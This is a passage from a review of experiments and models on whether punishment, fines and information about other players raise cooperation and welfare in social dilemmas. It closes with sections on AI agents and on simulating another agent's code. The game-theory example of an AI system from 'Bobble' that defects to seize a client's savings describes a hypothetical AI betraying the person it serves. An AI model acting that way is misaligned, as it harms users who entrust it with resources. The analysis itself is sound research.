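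Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak looked at earnings instead, in their 2008 paper *Winners don't punish*. According to the Harvard Gazette (2008), 104 students from the Boston area played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with costly punishment as a third option besides cooperating and defecting. Allowing punishment did not raise the average payoff. Players with the lowest payoffs tended to punish most often, and none of the five highest earners ever punished. This correlation is hard to interpret, because someone who happens to meet defectors will earn less and have more reason to punish.

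*When Punishment Pays* raises a more basic objection. Players in this experiment punished instead of cooperating, whereas in a public goods game they contribute first and punish afterwards. Two players also have little need for a separate punishment, since each can retaliate by defecting. In a larger group, defecting hurts the other contributors as well as the free-rider, while punishment lets a player target only the free-rider. The experiment is therefore better evidence about pairs than about public goods games.

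Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that earlier public goods experiments had found low earnings because they were too short. In 2008 they compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in groups of three. Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that over 50 rounds, players earned a lot more with punishment than without it. Gächter's explanation was that free-riders learn that there are punishers in the group, so people behave well and seldom have to punish. In the formula, ΔC stays high while s falls towards zero. According to Balliet and Van Lange's figures, punishment also raised contributions more in the long game, by 1.95 standard deviations compared with 0.71 in the short one.

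The peace broke down in the closing stage, when, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, people tried their luck or punished with impunity. Gächter argued that real interactions seldom have such a definite end. Evolutionary models also suggest caution because, as Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out, peer punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when players have more ways to punish.

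### Punishing the wrong people

In the experiments described so far, players mostly punished free-riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that whom players punish depends on where they come from. In the study, 1,120 undergraduates from 16 participant pools around the world played the same game. They played in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player received 20 tokens per round, with M = 1.6 and k = 3.

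In some cities, people punished players who had contributed at least as much as themselves about as harshly as they punished free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment*. Revenge is a likely motive, because people who were punished more in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. People contributed less where antisocial punishment was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 groups. It was harsher in countries with weaker norms against tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and in countries with a weaker rule of law.

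The table gives average contributions in five of the cities. The last column applies the accounting formula to them.

| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Tokens a group can spend on punishing per round before it loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 3.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | none |
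| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | none |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 places, with at least weak statistical significance, and made no significant difference in the other five. The effect on contributions therefore disappeared in some places but did not reverse. Earnings can still fall, because if punishment does not increase contributions, any punishing leaves the group poorer. In Athens, where people did punish, the averages imply a loss of earnings.

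Balliet and Van Lange found in their larger collection of studies that punishment raised contributions more in countries where more people say most others can be trusted. But trust on its own explained only 11% of the variation in effects. Saudi Arabia, for example, had one of the higher trust scores but a slightly negative effect.

Free-riders may also retaliate directly. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. The earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports that cooperation declined over time both in fixed groups and in groups that changed every round, and that participants wasted money on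 feuds.

Andrighetto and colleagues later ran a similar experiment and did not find that the chance to retaliate lowered cooperation. When players could communicate, contributions and earnings were higher whether or not retaliation was possible. A group that can talk may be able to agree on what counts as a fair contribution before anyone feels wronged.

Even players with good intentions will punish the wrong people if they cannot see who contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) varied the accuracy of this information in long public goods games. When players saw contributions accurately, harsher punishment led to higher contributions and higher earnings, net of punishment costs. When the information was imperfect, a standard punishment option significantly reduced earnings, even in the long run. A very severe option left earnings roughly where they would have been without punishment, because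 the gains from extra cooperation only just covered the cost of punishment.

This is good evidence that the effect on welfare can reverse sign, since the two kinds of game were part of one experiment and differed in what players could observe. A likely reason is that contributing protects players less from punishment when information is imperfect. Players then have less reason to contribute, and some of the punishment falls on people who already do. A longer game does not necessarily fix this, so Gächter, Renner and Sefton's result may depend on accurate information as well as on time.

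### An experiment with 360 conditions

The experiments above differ in group size, length, information and participants at the same time, so comparing them cannot establish how much each feature matters. Alsobay and colleagues varied many features together under one set of procedures. They posted a preprint in August 2025 and published the final paper, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, in *Science* in April 2026.

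The researchers varied 14 parameters. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and played between 1 and 30 rounds. Contributors got back between 0.06 and 0.7 coins for each coin they contributed. In some groups players could contribute any amount, while in others they had to contribute everything or nothing. Their 20 coins per round started either in their own account or in the common fund. Some groups could chat. The researchers also varied whether players saw what others had earned, who had punished or rewarded whom, and how many rounds were left.

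The remaining parameters concerned punishment and reward. In groups that allowed punishment, the smallest punishment a player could impose cost 1 to 4 coins, and each coin spent removed 1 to 4 coins from the target. Players in some groups could also pay to reward one another, and each coin spent gave the recipient 0.5 to 1.5 coins.

Each setting was tested in a pair of games, identical except that one allowed punishment. The first wave covered 320 conditions, spread evenly over the possible combinations, with one game planned for each, which gave breadth but little precision. For the second wave, the researchers chose 20 new settings at random, registered them in advance, and ended up with 8 to 12 usable games with punishment and as many without for each setting. Across both waves, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions.

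To compare such different games, Alsobay and colleagues rescaled each group's earnings:

efficiency = (group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

Efficiency is 0 when nobody contributes and 1 when everyone contributes everything. Both benchmarks exclude punishment and reward, so heavy punishment can push efficiency below 0 and generous rewards can push it above 1.

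In a game with no punishment or rewards, efficiency equals the share of coins that players contribute. Punishment lowers efficiency below that share. The first-wave averages given earlier (contributions of 80% and an efficiency of 0.63) imply that punishing destroyed roughly 17% of the gain available from cooperation, while the extra contributions added only 7%. The 17% figure is approximate because some groups also used rewards.

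The second wave showed the same pattern more weakly. Average contributions rose from 74% to 82%, while efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval that just included no change. The effect on efficiency varied widely between settings. Punishment cut it from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

The true range of effects is probably narrower, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates usually exaggerate it. But the researchers' tests found more variation than chance alone should produce, and the gains do not look like noise around a harmful effect. When the researchers grouped similar settings from the first wave into 20 clusters, punishment raised efficiency in one cluster by 0.25, more than three times the standard error. Punishment therefore seems to help in some public goods games and hurt in others, even with similar participants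 and identical software.

### Which features mattered

To find out what separated the good settings from the bad ones, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave. The model used the game's parameters and the earnings in the paired game without punishment to predict a group's earnings with punishment. They then shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the settings of the second wave and measured how much worse the predictions became. The table covers five of the features.

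| Feature | Increase in prediction error after shuffling | How it changed the outcome with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | improved it consistently |
| Coins start in the common fund | 18% | improved it if players could contribute any amount, worsened it if they had to choose all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | more rounds improved it only with chat |
| Option to reward | 4.6% | improved it consistently |
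| Strength of punishment (k) | about 0% | no clear effect |

Chat mattered more than three times as much as any other factor. This may be because punishing a free-rider is a public good: everyone benefits from the deterrence, while the punisher pays. A group that can talk can agree on what it expects and decide who will punish whom, so that six people don't punish the same offender while nobody punishes another.

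Chat may appear to make punishment more effective than it really does, because talking makes groups cooperate more even without punishment. The model is meant to adjust for this by including earnings in the paired game without punishment. But in the first wave, each pair had only one such game, which is a noisy measure of how well such groups usually do.

The result for game length partly supports Gächter, Renner and Sefton. When players could chat, longer games gave groups time to establish a norm, after which they presumably needed little punishment. The benefit was weaker when players could see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people may lose interest in enforcing a norm when they see free-riders or non-punishers earning more, or may fear retaliation if others can identify them.

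Without chat, longer games did not make punishment more effective. This is hard to reconcile with the 50-round experiment, because players in that kind of experiment normally cannot talk. But Alsobay and colleagues stopped at 30 rounds and used groups of up to 20, whereas the earlier experiment used groups of three. Without chat, norms may develop only in very small groups or very long games.

The effect of punishment also depended on whether coins started with the players or in the common fund, even though the options and payoffs were the same. Starting the coins in the fund, so that players had to withdraw them to free-ride, made punishment more effective when players could contribute any amount and less effective when they had to contribute everything or nothing. Visible earnings made the decrease larger in the all-or-nothing games and the increase smaller in the others. Alsobay and colleagues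 describe the reversal as surprising and do not explain it. A researcher who tested only one type of contribution and generalized to the other would have been wrong.

The near-zero role of punishment strength also looks odd, given that k appears in the accounting formula. The formula, though, takes as given how much people punish and how they respond. A larger k destroys more for each coin spent but also reduces the number of coins needed to deter someone, and these effects may roughly cancel. Alsobay and colleagues offer two interpretations: the social setting may matter more than the mechanics, or their model may have fitted quirks of the first wave. Ambrus and Greiner found that severity mattered, so it is too early to conclude that designers can ignore it.

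### The prediction contest

The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict average earnings with punishment in the 20 new settings. The forecasters had the same information as the models, including how well groups had done without punishment.

The usual score for such predictions is R², which here compares their squared errors with those from always guessing the first-wave average. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing that average. The best model scored 0.53. The academics' average prediction scored 0.02, and the public's scored 0.05. According to the *Science* paper, the model outperformed all 553 forecasters.

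Several details make this striking result less damning for the experts. The researchers recruited only 6 of the 53 academics by directly approaching people who had published papers on public goods games. The academics received no payment for accuracy and spent a median of 29 seconds on each prediction. The best member of the public did almost exactly as well as the model. With only 20 settings to predict, the 95% interval for the model's advantage over the academics' average prediction just included zero.

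The more useful finding is that a fairly simple model could predict the effect of punishment in new settings. The best model was a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of features and shrank the less useful terms towards zero. All five models the researchers tried had smaller errors than always predicting that punishment would make no difference. Differences between games therefore follow patterns that researchers can learn, at least within the range of games sampled.

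That range covers only public goods games, and nearly all the participants came from the online platform Prolific, where the researchers recruited only in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Nobody knows whether chat would help as much in a place with a lot of antisocial punishment. Players also always saw exactly what others had contributed, so the games did not include the imperfect information that reversed the effect for Ambrus and Greiner. The totals count only the group's own members, so they would not include harm to outsiders if a group used punishment to compete with another.

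The researchers do not offer the results as policy advice. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Almaatouq says there is a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. To learn how an intervention will work in a particular setting, a policymaker should run this kind of experiment there.

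### Incentives that maximise cooperation but not welfare

Theoretical models suggest that the conflict between cooperation and welfare extends beyond these participants. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, simulate 50 players playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Players tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally switch strategy at random.

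In the punishment version, some players cooperate and then pay 1 to take δ from any defector they meet. In the reward version, some cooperate and pay 1 to give δ to any cooperator they meet. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, especially when δ was large, but reward usually produced higher welfare. As δ rose, welfare generally increased under reward and decreased under punishment.

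The payoffs help to explain why. When δ = 3, a cooperator and a defector have a combined payoff of 1, but if the cooperator punishes, it falls to −3, which is worse than if both had defected. Two cooperators have a combined payoff of 2, which rises to 4 if one rewards the other. Reward has an advantage partly because a gift is assumed to be worth up to three times what it costs the giver. Rewards would look less attractive where gifts lose value in the transfer.

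People can also exploit such an assumption. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, one group used the chat to organise a ring of 15 players who spent all their coins on rewarding one another in every round. The group reached an efficiency of 27, compared with 1 for full cooperation, and the researchers excluded it as an outlier.

Han and colleagues also model an outside institution that pays to reward cooperators or fine defectors. Rewards and fines with the same effect on payoffs produced the same amount of cooperation, but rewards gave positive welfare under a much wider range of conditions. With either incentive, welfare could peak before everyone cooperated, and strengthening the incentive beyond that point reduced welfare. When a reward delivered 0.7 coins for each coin the institution spent, welfare peaked with only about half of the population cooperating. When a fine removed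 3 coins for each coin spent, it peaked with about 80% cooperating.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, work out where the best level lies. In one of their games, a cooperator pays c to give another player b. In a population of N players, cooperators earn less than defectors by c + b/(N − 1). The second term arises because a cooperator never receives its own gift. If each coin the institution spends changes the target's payoff by a coins, the spending per target that exactly closes this gap is

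[c + b/(N − 1)] / a.

With b = 2, c = 1, N = 100 and a = 0.8, this is about 1.28 coins per cooperator. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to this amount, and gets closer to it as players become more likely to copy whoever earns more. When players copy higher earners very reliably, a smaller reward still leaves defection more profitable, while a larger one costs more without persuading many more players to cooperate. A similar result holds for punishment, but the best amount was often zero. In the simulations, it was typically positive only when the benefit of cooperating was exceptionally large compared with its cost, such as 25 times the cost in their example.

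They also derive a condition under which reward does at least as well as an equally efficient punishment, whatever the institution spends per target. For 100 players, the condition holds if each coin spent changes the target's payoff by at least about 0.09 coins. This is very easy to meet, so the case for punishment in these models depends on it being considerably more efficient than reward.

Players in both sets of models only copy others who have done well. They cannot anticipate punishment, so a threat has no effect until defectors have lost money. When people can anticipate punishment or discuss it beforehand, the same deterrence may cost much less, and moderate punishment could then be worthwhile more often than it is in the models.

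## Fines and outside rules that displace voluntary cooperation

A fine from an outside authority makes free-riding more expensive, just as punishment by other players does, but it can also change what the act means. Parents who collect a child late are taking advantage of a teacher's patience, but if they pay a fine for it, they may feel entitled to the extra time. Economists say that an incentive *crowds out* people's other reasons to cooperate when it weakens them, and *crowds in* those reasons when it strengthens them.

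### When the total effect turns negative

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, model a person who decides how much to contribute to a public good. The motive to contribute one more unit is

material return + s + v,

where s is the incentive (a subsidy for contributing, or a fine avoided) and v is the social motive, which covers altruism, duty, fairness and the pleasure of helping. Economists usually assume that v stays the same whatever s is. In this model, v equals λ₀ when there is no incentive and λ₀(1 + λc + λm × s) when there is one. The term λc captures the effect of having any incentive at all, and λm captures the effect of its size. Introducing an incentive therefore changes the total motive by

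s + λ₀ × (λc + λm × s).

Suppose that any fine reduces the social motive by 30%, whatever its size (λc = −0.3 and λm = 0).

| Social motive without a fine (λ₀) | Change with a fine of 2 | Change with a fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +5 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| 10 | −1 | +2 |

The small fine increases cooperation among selfish people but reduces it among the most public-spirited, who have more voluntary motivation to lose. A larger fine increases everyone's cooperation here, but that isn't guaranteed. If λ₀ × λm is below −1, each increase in the fine removes more motivation than it adds.

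Crowding out often shrinks an incentive's effect without reversing it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala in which 192 German students could earn a bonus for contributing the most. Without a bonus, they contributed 37 units on average, compared with the 25 that selfish players would have contributed. With a high bonus, they contributed 53, compared with 50 for selfish players. The high bonus raised contributions by 16 units, but the voluntary part fell from 12 to 3.

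The survey covers 50 experiments and suggests several reasons for crowding out. In about half of them, the incentive may have made the situation look like a market, where people feel free to pursue their own interests. In others, people may have resented being controlled or learned something unwelcome about whoever set the incentive. In a trust game by Fehr and Rockenbach, for example, one player sent money to another and could threaten a fine if too little came back. Recipients returned less when threatened, and returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to.

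About 31% of the experiments showed crowding in, where incentives strengthen social motives. The survey's results don't show how often incentives backfire in ordinary life, because it covers games about sharing and social dilemmas, where people usually have a social motive that incentives can weaken.

### A forest quota in rural Colombia

In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999; published in *World Development* in 2000) compared an outside rule with simple conversation. Their study involved 112 people from three rural areas of Colombia, in 14 groups of eight. In each round, every player chose to spend between 0 and 8 months collecting firewood, which earned the player money but eroded the soil and made the water worse for everyone. The group earned the most if each player spent one month collecting firewood. Selfish players would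 settle on six months and earn 24% as much.

Every group first played at least eight rounds without talking. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still couldn't talk, but faced a quota of one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, and a player caught over the quota lost 100 pesos for each extra month. The expected penalty was 6.25 pesos per extra month, which was too little to make selfish players obey the quota, but enough that it should have moved them from six months to five and raised their earnings by 73%.

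| Average per player and round | Last 3 rounds before the change | First 3 rounds after | Last 3 rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota groups: months in the forest | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 |
| Quota groups: earnings in pesos | 403 | 537 | 366 |
| Talking groups: months in the forest | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| Talking groups: earnings in pesos | 369 | 455 | 470 |

The quota worked well until players discovered how little it cost to break it. Averaged over all nine rounds, it still raised earnings, from 377 pesos in the first stage to 449. Its effect looks negative by the end, although the final drop in earnings is only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

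Extraction ended at its old level, so the evidence for crowding out comes from comparing it with what a selfish player would take. A selfish player would take the amount that earned them the most, given what the others took. Players took 3.5 months less than this amount before the quota, but only 1.7 months less by the end. The penalty had lowered the selfish amount without lowering actual extraction, so players were apparently showing less voluntary restraint.

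The drop in earnings is weaker evidence because it includes the penalties. At 4.13 months, the expected penalty is about 20 pesos per round, roughly half of the 37-peso loss. If the fines went to a public budget that benefited the villagers, much of the harm would disappear.

The five quota groups also behaved very differently from one another. One became more cooperative and was earning 641 pesos per round by the end. In the other four, earnings fell from 373 to 296, and players took about as much as selfish players would. Cardenas and colleagues report results with and without the cooperative group. Excluding it makes the quota look worse, but there is no obvious reason to exclude a group because the rule worked there. No group had both a quota and a chance to talk, so the experiment didn't test whether conversation would have protected voluntary restraint.

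Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, disputes the presumption that outside authorities must solve all collective-action problems. Results from the groups that talked support her objection, since those groups improved and stayed better without any enforcement.

### A fine for late parents

The most famous fine that backfired was in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) recorded how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were more than 10 minutes late. The centres dropped it twelve weeks later without explanation.

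| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres that introduced the fine, and each rose by more than any of the four centres without it. If the fine had made no difference, a random choice of six centres out of ten would produce this pattern only once in 210 times. The evidence that this fine backfired is therefore quite strong, even with so few centres.

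It is less clear that the fine displaced a social motive. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents may have stopped seeing the extra care as a favour and started treating it as a service they could buy. But they also give an explanation that works for perfectly selfish parents. The original contract didn't mention lateness, so parents might have feared that being late too often would have serious consequences, such as losing their child's place. Once the centre introduced a fine, parents could conclude that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen.

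Gneezy and Rustichini say that they cannot tell from their data which of the two explanations is right. The results from the weeks after the fine ended seem to support the second slightly, because parents would not forget what they had learned about the owner. The first needs the extra assumption that people continue to treat the teacher's time as a commodity after it becomes free again.

Other experiments have found that an incentive can work at first but do harm after it ends. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe one by Reeson and Tisdell, in which Australian students had to make a minimum contribution to a public good for four rounds. Contributions rose during those rounds, then fell to 20% below their original level once the rule ended. A trial that stopped while the rule was in force would not have shown this drop.

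In later online surveys, people were given a version of the day-care story and a similar one about income tax. They said they would comply more under a fine, and returned to their original answers when it was removed. There was also very little sign that the fine displaced social motives. Answering a survey is different from having to collect a child on time, but these results count against assuming that fines generally work as prices.

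A French city had more success with a real fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, which began charging late parents in 2013. The fine was €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on family income, and the city could exclude the children of parents who were persistently late. A working group that included parents spent a year designing the scheme, and the city's main stated reason for it was the trouble that lateness caused staff.

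In the 11 centres with complete records, late pick-ups between January and May fell 42%, from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013. The comparison has no control group, and lateness rose in three of the centres. But staff had less reason to record lateness before the fine, so the true drop may be larger.

Lateness was already rare in Asnières, at about 0.6% of pick-ups compared with roughly 5% in Haifa. If this reflects a stronger sense of duty, the model predicts more crowding out there than in Haifa. Something about the scheme must have prevented or outweighed it. Deschamps and Pénin credit the consultation, the explanation and the structure of the fine, but the city introduced them together, so nobody can tell which mattered.

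### When formal rules raise cooperation

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that Tyran and Feld tested mild sanctions in a public goods game with 102 Swiss students. Average contributions did not change significantly when the experimenters imposed the sanctions, but compliance was much better when the players adopted them by referendum. A vote may make a rule feel more legitimate, but it also shows players that others want to cooperate. Groups that vote for sanctions may also be more cooperative to begin with, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of voting itself.

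Imposed rules can work too, even in rural Colombia. Rodriguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas ran a resource game there with 128 people from five communities. Cooperation stayed high under an imposed fine, whether large or small, but slowly declined in groups that had voted against a fine. In another Colombian resource game, reported by Cardenas in 2004, villagers without a fine extracted 44% less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they extracted 55% less than selfish players facing the same fine would have, which is a case of crowding in.

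These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier quota experiment. Cardenas suggests that the villagers in the 2004 study accepted the announced best level of extraction as a norm, and that the fine drew attention to it. Raising the fine had almost no further effect, which fits this explanation. But the earlier quota was also set at the best level for the group, so announcing a good target is not enough by itself.

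A fine can also reassure people who are willing to cooperate but afraid that others will take advantage of them. In an experiment by Shinada and Yamagishi, students at Hokkaido University contributed more when they knew that other players would face punishment for free-riding, even though they themselves would not. Like other kinds of reassurance, this could reduce cooperation in a game such as Chicken.

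Raising the chance that a contract is enforced can make people less trustworthy. Bohnet, Frey and Huck had 154 American students play a repeated contract game with different chances of enforcement. Students became more trustworthy in later rounds when the chance was low or high, but less trustworthy when it was intermediate. Strong enforcement can replace the social motive to cooperate, while weak enforcement leaves people dependent on trust and so gives them reason to preserve it.

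A fine therefore seems most likely to backfire when people already cooperate voluntarily and the penalty is too small or uncertain to make up for the cooperation it displaces. The risk is probably lower if the people affected helped choose the rule or see it as protection against free-riders. This is a plausible reading of separate experiments, but it has not been tested directly. The quota in the first Colombian study and the small fines in the later ones were all weak and imposed from outside, yet they had different effects.

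### Artificial agents

A reinforcement learning agent that maximises its own payoff has no social motive to displace, so λ₀ is zero. Its designers can give it one by putting weight on other agents' payoffs. But if that weight stays fixed when they introduce a fine, the effects of the fine and the social motive add up, and λc and λm are both zero. Crowding out would require training that made the weight depend on the incentive.

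Language models are harder to predict, because they learn from text in which people resent fines, treat them as prices and discuss the Haifa study. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models simulate participants in four classic experiments. Recent models reproduced the human findings in three, but in the fourth, on the wisdom of crowds, some gave unrealistically accurate answers. A language model might therefore reproduce crowding out even if it had no motive for the fine to displace.

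No one seems to have directly tested crowding out in artificial agents. The nearest evidence concerns effort on ordinary tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), offering money to a small model, Mistral 7B, lowered its average performance score from 5.105 to 5.010, and threatening punishment lowered it to 4.987. This looks a little like crowding out, but appeals to competition and to a sense of purpose also lowered the score, so the effect may not be specific to money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that offering models outcomes they appeared to prefer did not reliably change the quality of their work, so it is doubtful that such preferences are motives a fine could weaken.

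*Artificial Effort* (2026) varies whether a model is verbally offered money and whether it is given a standard or a human persona. Researchers could adapt this design to a social dilemma to help show whether a fine changes a model's own behaviour or only its imitation of a person.

Groups of language models may also choose different rules from groups of people. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), ten groups discussed rules for a public goods game. Nine included administrative penalties, although there was no overseer to apply them, and none of the groups adopted peer punishment. An outside optimiser, by contrast, chose enforcement. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes agents in a shared fishery who proposed laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down.

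Letting agents choose their own rules could therefore leave them with no effective rule. Researchers could test whether choosing a rule makes agents more likely to follow it, as it seems to for people, by giving every group the same enforceable fine and telling only some groups that their members had voted for it.

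## Information about the other player: simulation, similarity and messages

Punishment and fines change the game's payoffs, while other interventions change only what players know or believe about each other. Interventions of this second kind matter especially for software agents, because a company can let a customer run a copy of its agent, and two agents that use the same language model may well reach the same decision. Agents can also send each other messages, as people do.

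### Simulating the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to simulate the other, learn what the other is about to do, and choose the best response. The other player cannot tell whether it has been simulated.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

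| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, it earns more by defecting. Alice therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

Now suppose Bobble shares its code, so that Alice can pay $7,000 to learn what the system will do. Full cooperation is still not an equilibrium, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it blindly, and Bobble could then profit by defecting. In equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, so blind trust costs Alice an expected 0.07 × 100 = 7, the same as the fee. Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly the other time, so Bobble expects 150/6 = 25 from defecting, the same as from cooperating. Alice's average payoff is 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble's is 25, so both do better than before.

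Lowering the simulation fee doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because her five-in-six rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If the fee falls from 7 to 3, Bobble defects 3% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's average rises to 21.25. A fee above 20 leaves Alice with no gain, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Walking out remains an equilibrium at any positive fee, because if Alice is sure that Bobble will defect, she has no reason to pay to confirm it. Simulation therefore makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

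Kovařík and colleagues prove that this benefit extends to all *generalised trust games*, in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to a move first. Barring certain ties in the payoffs, simulation creates a new equilibrium that both players prefer to every old one, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

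The Joint Project game shows how simulation can harm both players. Two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second player then protects the money with a four-letter password, which the first player can try to guess. If the guess is correct, the first player gets 200 and the second gets −10. If it is wrong, the first player goes to prison and gets −999, while the second gets 123. Without simulation, the first player would have to guess among 456,976 possible passwords, so they leave the money alone and both players get 100.

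If the first player can simulate the second for a small reduction in payoff, the password is no longer secret, and the second player has good reason to refuse the partnership. Suppose that refusing gives both players 0 and that simulation lowers the first player's payoff by 7, as before. In the best remaining equilibrium, the second player accepts only 7% of the time. The first player's average payoff is then 7, and the second player's is 0.

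Simulation at a cost of 7 raises the total payoff from 0 to 41.25 in the trust game but cuts it from 200 to 7 in the Joint Project. The obstacle to cooperation in the trust game is that Alice cannot see what Bobble intends, whereas cooperation in the Joint Project depends on one player being unable to see what the other has done.

The simulator can also be the one who loses. In another of their examples, the simulator chooses a row and the other player chooses a column:

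| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the simulator chooses Down and gets 2. But if the column player expects to be simulated, it does better with Right, because the simulator's best response to Right is Up. The simulator then gets 1 instead of 2, and the column player gets 2. This can happen even when simulation is free and the simulator could choose not to use it.

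In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the effect is clearest if someone pays one player to simulate every time, which in effect lets the other player move first. With the matrices used earlier, the simulated hunter chooses stag, knowing that the simulator will follow, and each gets 5. The simulated driver goes straight, knowing that the simulator will swerve, and gets 5 while the simulator gets 1. If both drivers would otherwise have chosen at random, each would have averaged 1.67. Simulation therefore prevents crashes and raises the total from 3.33 to 6, but leaves the simulator worse off before the subsidy. (Kovařík and colleagues describe the random equilibrium as worse for both players than either of the others. That cannot be true of Chicken as defined here, because a driver who swerves sometimes meets another who swerves too, and so averages more than S.)

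Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation will help is computationally hard for games in general. However, finding the equilibria is quick when simulation deducts only a little from the simulator's payoff and the game's payoffs have no ties. In some games, both players do best when the deduction is above zero but not very large.

### Predicting only the probabilities

An agent may base its choice on randomness that a simulator cannot reproduce. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study *mixed-strategy simulation*, which reveals only how likely each move is. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent would learn nothing useful by simulating a robot that picks each move a third of the time.

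Their trust game resembles the one with Bobble. Bob sends a robot to borrow Alice's money. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each get 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she gets −100 and Bob gets 100. Simulating the robot costs Alice 2. If simulation revealed the robot's actual move, the reasoning from the first trust game would apply, and Alice could average 17.6 and Bob 20.

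If simulation reveals only the probabilities, this benefit disappears. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating. Bob can keep lowering the probability to about 83.5%, because Alice gains on average from trusting any robot that cooperates more than 100/120 = 83.3% of the time. But at 83.5% she expects to gain only 0.2 from trusting, which doesn't cover the simulation fee of 2. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and she walks out, as in the original game.

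Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation cannot help in any game where the robot sees the simulator's move before acting. But a small change to the game can restore the benefit. Suppose Alice can also choose partial trust, which the robot cannot tell apart from full trust. Partial trust gives each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. Alice now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob gains more from full trust, so Bob has a reason to make the robot cooperate at least that often, which leaves Alice enough profit to make simulation worthwhile. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates 88% of the time and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes chooses partial trust without simulating. Both make a profit if simulating reduces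 Alice's payoff only slightly.

Hidden randomness helps when cooperation requires privacy. In the Joint Project, a thief who learns that the second player chooses a password at random still doesn't know the password.

| What simulation reveals | Basic trust game | Joint Project |
|---|---|---|
| The actual move | both can gain | both lose |
| Only the probabilities | no benefit | no harm |

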